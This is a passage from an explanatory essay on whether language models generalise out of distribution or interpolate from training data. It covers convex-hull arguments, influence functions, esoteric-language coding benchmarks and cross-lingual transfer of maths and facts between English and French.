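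## Breadth of training data and tests of real novelty

The explanations so far have assumed that the training data contain no French maths. But data drawn from much of the web may include some of nearly every kind of text, even rare ones. According to the interpolation account, models trained on very broad data seldom meet anything new, and their apparent OOD success is interpolation, which means working out an answer from similar examples on either side of it.

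Broad training data could also help a model learn a more general rule, which can work far from every training example. Li and Webb's networks learned such a rule when their training was more varied. To find out whether this effect or interpolation matters more, researchers can remove the training examples most similar to the test. Performance should then collapse if the model was interpolating, and hold up if it had learned a general rule.

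### What it means to lie between examples

Interpolation has a standard geometric definition. If each training input is a list of numbers $x_i$, a new input $x$ is an interpolation when it is a weighted average of training inputs:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i=1.$$

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the training inputs. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Anything outside the hull is an extrapolation.

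Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that by this definition models hardly ever interpolate. A point outside the hull is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and the more numbers an input has, the more directions there are in which this can happen. For points spread evenly through a ball of $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is large, new points usually fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds about

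$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For $d=100$ this is about 11 trillion examples. For a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 numbers ($d=784$), it would be about $10^{115}$.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in the representations of a trained image network, which consist of 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were inside the hull. This fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They concluded that extrapolation is normal and that being outside the hull does not predict failure, since such networks classify images very well.

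This is a good objection to the hull as a measure of novelty, but it doesn't show that the networks can handle OOD inputs, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even when the training and test distributions are the same. The distance from the hull may also matter. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reported that the extent of extrapolation for one set of small photographs was about 27% of the hull's diameter. It argued that what a network learns inside the hull therefore largely determines its answers just outside.

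Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be drawn in a different space. Suppose a network has seen a clock hand at 0° and at 90°, and the new input is 45°. As an angle, 45° lies between the training examples, so the new input is an interpolation. But if we describe the hand by the coordinates of its tip, the examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the same input becomes an extrapolation because (0.71, 0.71) is not on the straight line between them.

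To find the simpler description, he trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the original network to classify images about as accurately as before, and better networks needed fewer. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull.

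Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can create this impression. They applied common methods for plotting data in two dimensions to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but in the resulting plots many appeared to lie between others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is harder to dismiss because it kept the information the network needed to classify the images. But he too concluded that the hull is the wrong criterion. A point can be inside the hull and still be far from every example, and in his tests accuracy was more closely related to a point's distance from the training examples than to whether it was inside the hull.

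In the interpolation account, the relevant distance is between representations. A French maths problem is close to an English one only if the model has learned to represent them similarly, so the account conflicts less with the principle of shared representations than it first seems to. As with alignment between languages, the distance predicts OOD success only if someone measures it before the test.

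### Evidence that the data do the work

The best early evidence for the account came from images. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. It remained much more accurate than earlier classifiers on sketches and other unusual pictures of familiar objects. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested several possible reasons for this advantage, including the captions, the training method and the number of images, and found that the variety of the training images accounted for most of it. Training with captions on the narrower ImageNet collection did not produce the advantage.

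In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues discarded the training images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP's overall accuracy stayed high. In 2024 they kept only natural photographs, discarding drawings and other renditions, and much of the OOD performance disappeared. CLIP therefore did not need close copies of the test images, but training on drawings of some kind helped a great deal. A model that classifies a sketch of a violin after training on photographs of violins and sketches of other things is combining an object and a style that appeared only separately in its training data, so part of CLIP's success may still be composition.

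Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* that developers now get high test scores from language models by fine-tuning them on huge numbers of problems similar to those in the tests. If pretraining supplied the ability and fine-tuning merely brought it out, a model with no pretraining should fail. They therefore fine-tuned networks with random parameters on millions of maths or programming problems, with solutions written by other models. The creators of these datasets had removed problems that closely matched the tests.

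| Model and test | Fine-tuning only (%) | Pretraining and fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, school maths | 79.5 | 93.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, maths competitions | 27.1 | 47.9 |
| 14 billion parameters, programming competitions | 51.0 | 60.3 |

Pretraining still helped, especially with competition maths, but a model that had never read ordinary prose solved half of the programming problems. A high score on a difficult test may therefore come from learning from a few million similar examples. This does not show that models with full pretraining succeed in the same way. Hassid and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which they say requires pretraining, and they acknowledge that maths and programming depend unusually little on knowledge of the world.

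The models Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned appeared to learn nothing that carried over between subjects. Even with full pretraining, those fine-tuned on programming solved at most 0.1% of the maths problems, and those fine-tuned on maths solved at most 0.4% of the programming problems. Much of the failure may lie in how the models presented their answers, so these scores may not show that fine-tuning teaches only the subject in the data. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.2% on school maths when the answer had to be in the required format, inside a box, but 61.8% when any recognisable final answer counted. After fine-tuning on programming, it scored 0.1% with the box required. The paper gives the lenient scores only for models without fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the programming models had lost the ability to do maths or had only stopped writing the answer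 in a box.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

Instead of removing documents and training again, researchers can estimate what would happen if they did. An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one training document $z$ counted slightly more. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the influence of $z$ on the log-probability of the answer is

$$I(z)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z).$$

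The last factor is the direction in which moving the parameters $\theta$ makes the document more likely, and the first is the direction that makes the answer more likely. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in each direction. A document has a large positive influence when learning it would make the answer more likely without making the model's predictions on other documents much worse.

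The result is an approximation. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and learns the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. If we add a second copy of the 9, the influence calculation predicts that the parameter will rise to 6.33, but retraining gives 6.

$H$ is too big to compute exactly for a large model, so in 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that worked for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents, which suggests that the models were not simply reciting a few of them. In small models, the most influential documents often shared words with the answer. In larger models, they were more often related in theme, and were sometimes in another language. But when the researchers reversed the order of the key phrases in an influential document, its influence fell almost to zero, so the models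 had learned from related documents less flexibly than a person would.

Laura Ruis and colleagues used the method in 2024 to compare how models recall facts with how they reason. They ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to factual questions and simple maths problems. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For maths problems they hardly ever did, but they tended to show how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers, in formulas, worked examples or computer code. A document that influenced one slope calculation also tended to influence others, while the influential documents for different facts had little in common.

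This counts against a crude version of the interpolation account, in which a model stores answers and retrieves the nearest. It is compatible with a subtler version that measures closeness by procedure, since a new slope calculation uses the same procedure as other slope calculations. The evidence is also limited because five million documents are a small sample of a pretraining collection, and the sample could have missed an influential document containing the answer. Also in 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that the documents that state a fact are often not those with the most influence on a model's ability to produce it. Not finding an answer in the top-ranked documents is therefore weaker evidence than finding it there.

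### Programming in rare languages

Another approach is to test models on tasks that are likely to be rare in their training data. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked models to solve them in five languages that people invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight single-symbol commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 684,596 projects carried the label Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays.

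The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the rare languages, the highest score was 11.2%, and the models solved only problems in the easiest of four groups. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. In Brainfuck, many programs ran but carried out the wrong steps, while in the three rarest languages, 70% to 100% of attempts were not valid programs.

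Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to the scarcity of training data, but languages such as Brainfuck are also difficult by design. They reply that models do well on very hard maths. This shows that models can handle difficult problems, but not that Brainfuck is difficult in a comparable way. They accept that they cannot see the training data and that a firm causal claim would need an invented language, so that researchers could vary how much training text a model gets.

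The gap looks much smaller in results from June 2026. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models a workspace where they could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit each solution up to three times. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% on four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. In March, the best Brainfuck score listed on the EsoLang-Bench website for a system with such tools was 13.8%.

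The strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate code in Brainfuck, a rare language, instead of writing it directly. This technique is called metaprogramming. To add two whole numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 characters of code, which passed every test. When the researchers prohibited generators, scores fell steeply, as these figures for GPT-5.4 on Brainfuck show.

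| Conditions | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5 |
| Up to five attempts, with the results of running each | 6.2 |
| Workspace, Brainfuck written directly | 36 |
| Workspace, generators allowed | 98.8 |

The first two rows come from the original study, whose procedure differed in several ways, so the differences between rows measure each factor's effect only approximately. But the model and the problems were the same, and the low scores did not show that the model was unable to solve the problems in Brainfuck. Much of the difficulty was in writing long programs without a mistake.

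This success partly fits the interpolation account, because the models turned an unfamiliar task into the familiar one of writing Python. They still had to work out how the rare language behaves to generate correct code, and weaker models could not do this unaided. Telling them to use generators hardly helped. When the researchers instead gave them a library of general helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

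### A missing digit

Researchers who train their own models can guarantee that something is missing from the training data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained networks on 10,000 sums, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, in which the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers like 10. They then tested the networks on sums that contained zero or had zero as the answer. The largest network had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

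None of the networks generalised to zero, however long they trained. Pretraining on English text without digits or mathematical symbols, but with number words, did not change this. Pretraining did help once the training data included a few sums with zero. With 64 such sums, the pretrained network solved over 60% of the test. On average, it needed about half as many of these sums as a network without pretraining to reach the same accuracy.

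Zeng and colleagues repeated the test, leaving out each of the other digits in turn. The networks did best on digits in the middle of the range and worst on 0 and 9. In base 8, which has only the digits 0 to 7, the hardest were 0 and 7. So 7 became hard when it was the last digit, which suggests that its position in the range mattered more than the number itself. A network may be able to place a missing 5 by its similarity to 4 and 6, but 0 has neighbours on only one side. Consistent with this, the networks represented middle digits as similar to a larger number of other digits. The researchers present this as initial evidence, since 9 is also the digit after which carrying begins.

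This is the clearest sign of interpolation in any of these tests, because the researchers controlled every sum the networks saw. It is weaker evidence about the largest current models. Two models with about a billion parameters also failed when given new symbols for the digits, but they are very small by current standards, and none of the networks wrote out intermediate steps.

### Games without instructions

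ARC-AGI-3 tests much larger models on tasks that its designers keep private. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026. Each task is a small game without instructions, and the player has to learn the controls and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and on 3 September the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

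On the same day, the foundation also reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what it can read at each step. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and which the foundation uses to compare them. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a model's record of earlier steps. The 37-point difference therefore reflects the combination of model and software rather than progress over time. As with Brainfuck, a low score under one set of conditions did not reliably show what the same model could do under another.

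The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months is harder to interpret. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar games. Developers may also have trained them on many similar games, as Hassid and colleagues say usually happens after a difficult new test appears. Keeping the test games private prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still train models on similar games because the published examples show what kind to expect.

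### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without knowing what the models were trained on, and the leading developers do not publish their training data. Influence functions don't solve this problem, because they require both the training documents and the model's parameters. Counts of public projects, like those for Brainfuck, are only a rough substitute. They leave out private collections and any practice that developers generate themselves, which can be unlimited even in a rare language if they have an interpreter and a set of problems. Sharma and Chopra argue that nobody has a commercial reason to generate it, which is plausible but may become less so once a test is well known.

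A high score on a new test is good evidence that a model can do the task, but weak evidence of OOD generalisation unless similar tasks can be shown to have been rare or absent in training. A low score may not mean that the model lacks the ability, since GPT-5.4 went from 2.5% to 98.8% on Brainfuck without any further training. Experiments with known training data, such as the one with zero, let researchers check whether similar tasks appeared in training, but they have mostly used small models.

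A more convincing test would remove one kind of example from a known collection, train a reasonably large model on the rest, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full collection. In Barak's example, this would mean removing all French maths, including any stray French in documents that are supposed to be English.

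## Maths learned in English and solved in French

Barak's example depends on three premises: the training data contained no maths in French, the model solves French maths problems anyway, and it did not learn from translated text how French and English correspond. If the data contained French maths, the problems were not OOD. If the model had read many translations, it could have translated the French questions into English. Researchers have evidence on all three premises, but it comes from different models trained in different ways.

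### French text in English collections

A developer who collects English text from the web also collects some French. Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer documented this in 2022 in the training data of several supposedly English models. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, which is within the error rate of good language classifiers, but in large collections this was still hundreds of millions of tokens. The models did better in a language when the training data contained more of it.

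Suppose an English collection of a trillion tokens is 0.05% French, and 1% of the French is maths. The collection contains five million tokens of French maths. If a problem and its solution take 200 tokens, the model trains on 25,000 solved problems in French.

Translations also end up in training data by accident. In 2023 Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster searched the training data of PaLM, a language model Google released in 2022, and found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering at least 44 languages. When they trained smaller models without the bilingual text, translation got worse, though the effect shrank as the models grew.

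The premise that the data contain no French maths is therefore implausible for any large model trained on the open web. French web pages include school exercises and lecture notes, and developers who want their models to work in French also collect French text on purpose.

### Training without bilingual documents

Researchers can more easily test whether models need translated text, because they can remove it and train again. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1.35 billion parameters in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They paired English with French, German or Spanish, using a collection of 120 billion tokens for each pair, half in each language. For each pair, they trained two models from scratch, one on the whole collection and the other on a version without bilingual documents.

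To find these documents, they estimated the share $p$ of each document that was in French and calculated its entropy,

$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Entropy is zero for a document in one language and highest for an even mixture. About 5% of the documents had an entropy above 0.1. A large language model checked these and confirmed that about 2% of the whole collection was bilingual. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.1 corresponds to a French share of about 2%, so a 1,000-word English page that quoted and translated one short French sentence could have stayed in. The filtered collection probably still contained some translations.

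The table gives the results for the English and French models. The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers to questions in French.

| Test | All documents | No bilingual documents | Only translations put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 |
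| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 38.0 | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Science questions | 29.1 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 52.6 | 47.9 | 52.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 61.5 | 66.3 | 61.5 |

Over all three pairs, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back the translated documents, which made up 14% of the bilingual documents, raised it to 20.2. Putting back instead the documents that mixed languages without translating raised it only to 12.4, though they were five times as common.

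Shao and colleagues report that scores for understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Some French scores changed by more, but in both directions, which looks more like noise than harm. The models were also weak, so they had little ability to lose on these tests, where guessing would score about 25% on the science questions and 50% on the paraphrases.

They then looked at why translation had suffered so much. When asked to translate 1,000 English sentences into German, the model trained on everything wrote German 87% of the time. The model trained without bilingual documents did so only 44% of the time, and otherwise mostly repeated the English. When it did write German, it kept the gist but lost details, such as leaving "immediately" out of a sentence about grants and changing a man's "kids" to his family.

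The models' representations showed a similar pattern. At a middle layer, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its correct translation 93.7% of the time with all the documents and 92.5% without the bilingual ones. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. Text in separate languages was therefore enough for the models to match most sentences by meaning, but they matched individual words less well. This could matter for maths, where a model that broadly understands a problem but confuses "seven" with "eight" gets the wrong answer.

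The experiment is good evidence that a model can do without most translated text and still handle two languages. But it does not test the empty cell, because Shao and colleagues kept French text on all subjects, and the model could learn science in French from those pages. A model that learned each language separately, with no transfer between them, might have produced the same stable scores. The experiment also included no maths test.

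### What English practice does for French

Systematic comparisons of how well models do maths in different languages began in 2022 with MGSM, a test by Freda Shi and colleagues. They had 250 school problems from GSM8K translated into ten languages. Large models that wrote out a chain of thought did surprisingly well, even in Bengali and Swahili, which were very rare in their training data. Smaller models did much worse.

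Researchers can test whether maths ability transfers between languages by giving a model extra maths practice in English only and measuring what happens in other languages. This is more informative than a good score on MGSM, which does not show where the ability came from. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*. They trained the model on 1,000 English problems using reinforcement learning, then tested it on 500 problems in eleven languages, instructing it to reply in the language of the question. They repeated the training with the same problems added in Russian, and then in both Russian and French. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

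| Training | English | French | Swahili | Telugu | Average of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 62.6 | 18.0 | 26.6 | 50.9 |
| English | 79.2 | 68.2 | 19.4 | 27.4 | 54.2 |
| English and Russian | 78.4 | 67.2 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 57.9 |
| English, Russian and French | 79.0 | 69.2 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 58.4 |

English practice raised the French score by 5.6 points, slightly more than it raised the English score. Practice in French then added very little. Each score comes from a single attempt at 500 problems and has a standard error of about two points, so the last three French scores are too close to tell apart. The benefit of English practice seems to have carried over to French almost completely.

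The improvement hardly carried over to Swahili and Telugu, where scores rose by about one point. Other models have even larger gaps between languages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which another team had fine-tuned on worked solutions, solved 86.2% of the problems in English but only 18.4% in Swahili and 17.6% in Telugu.

Yang and colleagues also measure transfer by dividing the relative gain in a new language by the relative gain in the training language. They point out that this ratio needs to be read alongside the scores. Swahili rose from 18.0% to 19.4%, a relative gain of 7.8%, while English rose from 74.8% to 79.2%, a relative gain of 5.9%. The ratio is 1.3, which suggests excellent transfer, although the model still failed about four in five Swahili problems.

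Adding a second language, Russian, raised the average from 54.24% to 57.87%, the largest gain in the experiment. Six further languages together added less than two points. Extra data explains only part of the gain from Russian, because training on 2,000 English problems gave 55.82%. Using the same problems in both languages scored about one point higher than using different ones, averaged over four tests. The Russian problems helped most in languages other than English and Russian, including Swahili and Telugu.

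Qwen2.5 already solved 62.6% of the French problems before fine-tuning, and its pretraining almost certainly included maths in French. Fine-tuning in English may therefore have improved a skill the model already had in both languages, which is easier than applying a skill to French for the first time.

### The language of the working

A model could also answer a French question by doing the maths in English. Yang and colleagues found signs of this when they removed the instruction to reply in the language of the question. The model trained only on English problems then replied in a different language 76% of the time, and its average score rose from 54.2% to 57.8%. The model trained on English and Russian almost always replied in the language of the question and scored 58.4%.

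The second model's advantage was 3.7 points with the instruction and 0.6 points without it. The model therefore learned much more from the Russian problems about reasoning in the language of the question without losing accuracy than about maths. That is an improvement for someone who wants to read the solution in French, but it also means that a score used as evidence of transfer can change because the model reasons in a different language, even if its command of maths stays the same.

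The training method also matters. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on English problems and tested it on MGSM and a harder set. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training in English | MGSM, English | MGSM, French | Harder set, English | Harder set, French |
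|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 38.9 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 76.6 | 62.7 | 55.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the French score on MGSM by 17 points but barely changed the English score, so it can hardly have taught the model much new maths. More likely, the model could already solve many of these problems and learned to use that ability, or to present its answer in the required form, when the question was in French.

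Reinforcement learning did far better on MGSM, leading by 20 points in French. On the harder set, the lead disappeared in French, German and Spanish but remained large in Chinese and Japanese. In a smaller comparison by Yang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 English problems lowered the average for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu from 27.4% to 22.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to carry over better, but how much better depends heavily on the test and the language.

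Huang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on German translations of the problems gave higher scores than training on the English originals, even on tests in English (91.0% against 85.8%). They suggest that the methods differ partly because models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes reason in a different language from the question.

### Why some languages do worse

French has an enormous amount of text on the web and a grammar fairly close to English, so models' good results in French do not show which of these helps. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such factors. They wrote 100 school problems as templates in 15 languages and filled each with 20 sets of names and numbers, making 30,000 questions. Native speakers checked the translations and adapted currencies and units. New numbers reduce the risk that a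 model has memorised the answers, and models did score about three points lower on the new versions than on the originals.

They tested models from several families and fitted a statistical model to every answer. If $\pi$ is the probability of a correct answer, the main part of their equation is

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\beta_1\,\text{size}+\beta_2\,\text{resources}+\beta_3\,\text{reasoning}+\beta_4\,\text{distance}+\dots,$$

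where "resources" is the logarithm of the number of web pages in the language, "reasoning" records whether the model used a long chain of thought, and "distance" measures how much the grammar differs from English. The remaining terms allow for interactions between these factors, the difficulty of each problem and the general strength of each model.

Model size had the largest effect. Among the properties of languages, the amount of text mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.77 per standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68%. Grammatical distance had a coefficient of −0.25, which would lower accuracy from 50% to 44%. The effect of distance is hard to interpret because distant languages also tend to need more tokens for the same text. Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed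 the gap between languages with more and less text, but helped little with grammatically distant languages.

Enevoldsen and colleagues looked for the right numbers at each stage of the written solutions and found that the disadvantage of languages with less text grew as the solution went on. The coefficient for the amount of text was 0.32 for picking out the numbers in the question, 0.45 for the intermediate results and 0.77 for the final answer. The models therefore struggled with more than reading the question. Part of the disadvantage was unrelated to arithmetic, because the models put their final answer in the required box 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi.

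These results count against the simplest version of Barak's example, in which a model understands the French question and then applies a skill that is independent of language. But they do not show how much of the skill comes from English. When a language has more web pages, a model can learn more of its words and also sees more maths written in it, and the equation cannot separate the two effects.

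Among three model families with published training data, those trained on a larger share of English did better in English relative to other languages. Olmo 2 scored 41.7 points higher in English and Olmo 3 scored 25.0 points higher, with pretraining data that were about 90% English. The difference was only 7.0 points for EuroLLM, with about 50% English. Apertus, with about 40%, scored 20.7 points higher in other languages than in English, partly because its largest version scored only 23% in English. The families differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the mix of languages caused the gaps.

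### Facts learned in one language

With facts, researchers have come closer to ensuring that a model sees something in only one language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed texts stating these facts into the pretraining data of models learning English and Arabic. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination, so some facts appeared only in Arabic and others only in English.

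After training, they asked multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted the equation

$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times a fact appeared in languages $A$ and $B$. Their measure of transfer from $B$ to $A$ is $100\,\beta_B/\beta_A$. It would be 100% if reading a fact in one language were as useful as reading it in the other.

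For a model with 360 million parameters, the average over both directions was 0.9%, so a fact must appear about 110 times in one language to help as much as one appearance in the other. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English and Arabic. The straight-line equation is a simplification, since early appearances of a fact help more than later ones, but this can hardly explain a result so close to zero.

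To find the cause, they made a second copy of English in which each word had a different token number, so the two languages had the same grammar and content but no tokens in common. Transfer was −2.6%, which is zero within the measurement error. The model had learned similar arrangements of tokens in the two copies, and a single linear mapping would have aligned them fairly well, but it had not matched each token with its counterpart. This fits the earlier studies in which representations in two languages were similar but not interchangeable.

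When the researchers forced twin tokens to share half of their initial representation, transfer rose to 82.7%, compared with 8.6% when the tokens shared a fifth. In the Arabic experiment, replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised transfer from 0.9% to 12.6%. A shuffled dictionary raised it only to 3.0%, so the shared tokens have to carry the same meaning. Most of the gap remained even with the right dictionary, so tokens are only part of the explanation for natural languages.

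French is a more favourable case than Arabic because it shares an alphabet and many names and word fragments with English. Such overlap may also explain why Blum and colleagues found much better transfer in their invented biographies, where names, cities and years looked the same in both languages.

### Missing knowledge or uncertain answers

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, had proposed a less drastic explanation of the gap in facts. They tested large finished models, including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, on questions based on Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer in Hindi that the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992, but often gave the wrong year in Hebrew.

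If the model had no access to the fact in Hebrew, its answers should be unrelated to the right year. But over many attempts they were scattered around it. Piratla and colleagues concluded that the model usually prefers the same answer in both languages and is only less sure of it in one of them. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has a score $z_k$, and the probability of giving answer $k$ is

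$$\Pr(k)=\frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}},$$

with a smaller $\alpha$ in the weaker language. Suppose that three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With $\alpha=3$ the model gives the first answer 95% of the time, and with $\alpha=1$ only 67% of the time. If we ask many times and take the most common answer, we get the same one in both cases.

Piratla and colleagues therefore combined ten attempts at each question. The gap between languages shrank steadily as they added attempts, and they estimated that uncertainty rather than missing knowledge explained it in 90% to 95% of examples. They limit the claim to languages well represented in the training data.

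This explanation can't account for Gaber and colleagues' result. In their test, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability (after adjusting for length), with no random sampling. If the right answer had usually had the highest adjusted probability, even by a small margin, the model would still have scored well.

Both results may hold for the models tested. Gemini and GPT-5 are far larger than the models trained on invented facts, and transfer rose somewhat with size. They have also had further training. In addition, a fact with a Wikipedia page only in Hindi may still appear in other languages elsewhere on the web. Piratla and colleagues also found that writing just the names in a question in their original script removed 60% to 70% of the gap in Gemini 2.0 models. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in recognising a rare name in another script, which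 is close to Gaber and colleagues' explanation.

A skill has some advantages over a fact in transferring between languages. A fact about Cultramive depends on one rare name, while a model uses addition in a vast number of documents, and sharing one rule saves more description length than sharing one fact. Digits and symbols such as "+" are also usually the same tokens in English and French, so a French problem written with digits already contains part of the link that Gaber and colleagues had to supply.

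The results on maths and on invented facts are not comparable, so they don't establish that skills transfer between languages and facts don't. The results on invented facts come from pretraining in which the researchers controlled every appearance of the facts, whereas the results on maths come from fine-tuning models that had already read maths in many languages. A fair comparison would add an invented skill, such as a new arithmetic operation, to the pretraining data in one language only, and measure its transfer with the same equation.

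### From code to prose

Even within one language, a model may fail to apply a skill learned in one notation to problems written in another. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems that ask for the shortest time needed to finish a task. If boiling eggs takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and mixing takes 2 once both are ready, the answer is 12 minutes, because the chopping can happen while the eggs boil. In general, the answer is the duration of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

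The researchers wrote each problem in three forms: ordinary prose, a graph showing which steps must come before others, and a Python program with its inputs. They fine-tuned models on one form and tested them on all three, using 1,364 training problems, four training methods and three model families. Training nearly always improved results on the form it used. Training on graphs or code helped with prose only sometimes, and in some cases made prose results worse. The same pattern held for larger models and for maths and physics problems.

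This contrasts with the French results, where English practice helped about as much in French as in English. A French maths problem presents the same information as its English translation, in much the same order, but the two versions of the planning task present the steps differently. In the code version, the model receives the finished program and a list of steps, and only has to work out the result. In the prose version, it must first find the steps and their order in a description. In the notation used for composition, training on code gives practice in the skill $f$ but little in $\psi$, which prepares the input to $f$.

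Training on graphs still made later training on prose more effective. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on prose solved 78.2% of the prose problems, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on prose alone. In the reverse order it solved only 43.1%. Lin and colleagues found that training on graphs first helped with reinforcement learning but hardly at all with supervised fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the missing digit, where pretraining helped only once the training data included a few sums with zero.

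### How to test the empty cell

None of these studies removed maths from one natural language before pretraining. An experiment that did so would combine the methods of Shao and colleagues and Gaber and colleagues. Researchers would start with a known collection of English and French text and train three models of the same design. One would train on the full collection, one on a version without French maths, and one on a version without maths in either language. Researchers would replace the removed text with other text in the same language, so that every model trained on the same amount of English and French.

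If $A$ is a model's accuracy on French maths problems, the share of the skill that the model gets without any French maths is

$$T=\frac{A_{\text{no French maths}}-A_{\text{no maths}}}{A_{\text{everything}}-A_{\text{no maths}}}.$$

If the accuracies were 35%, 5% and 45%, for example, $T$ would be 75%. $T$ would be near 100% for a model like $f$, which solves maths problems in any language, and near zero for one like $g$, which solves them only in English. Retraining all three models without bilingual documents would show how much of the transfer depends on translations.

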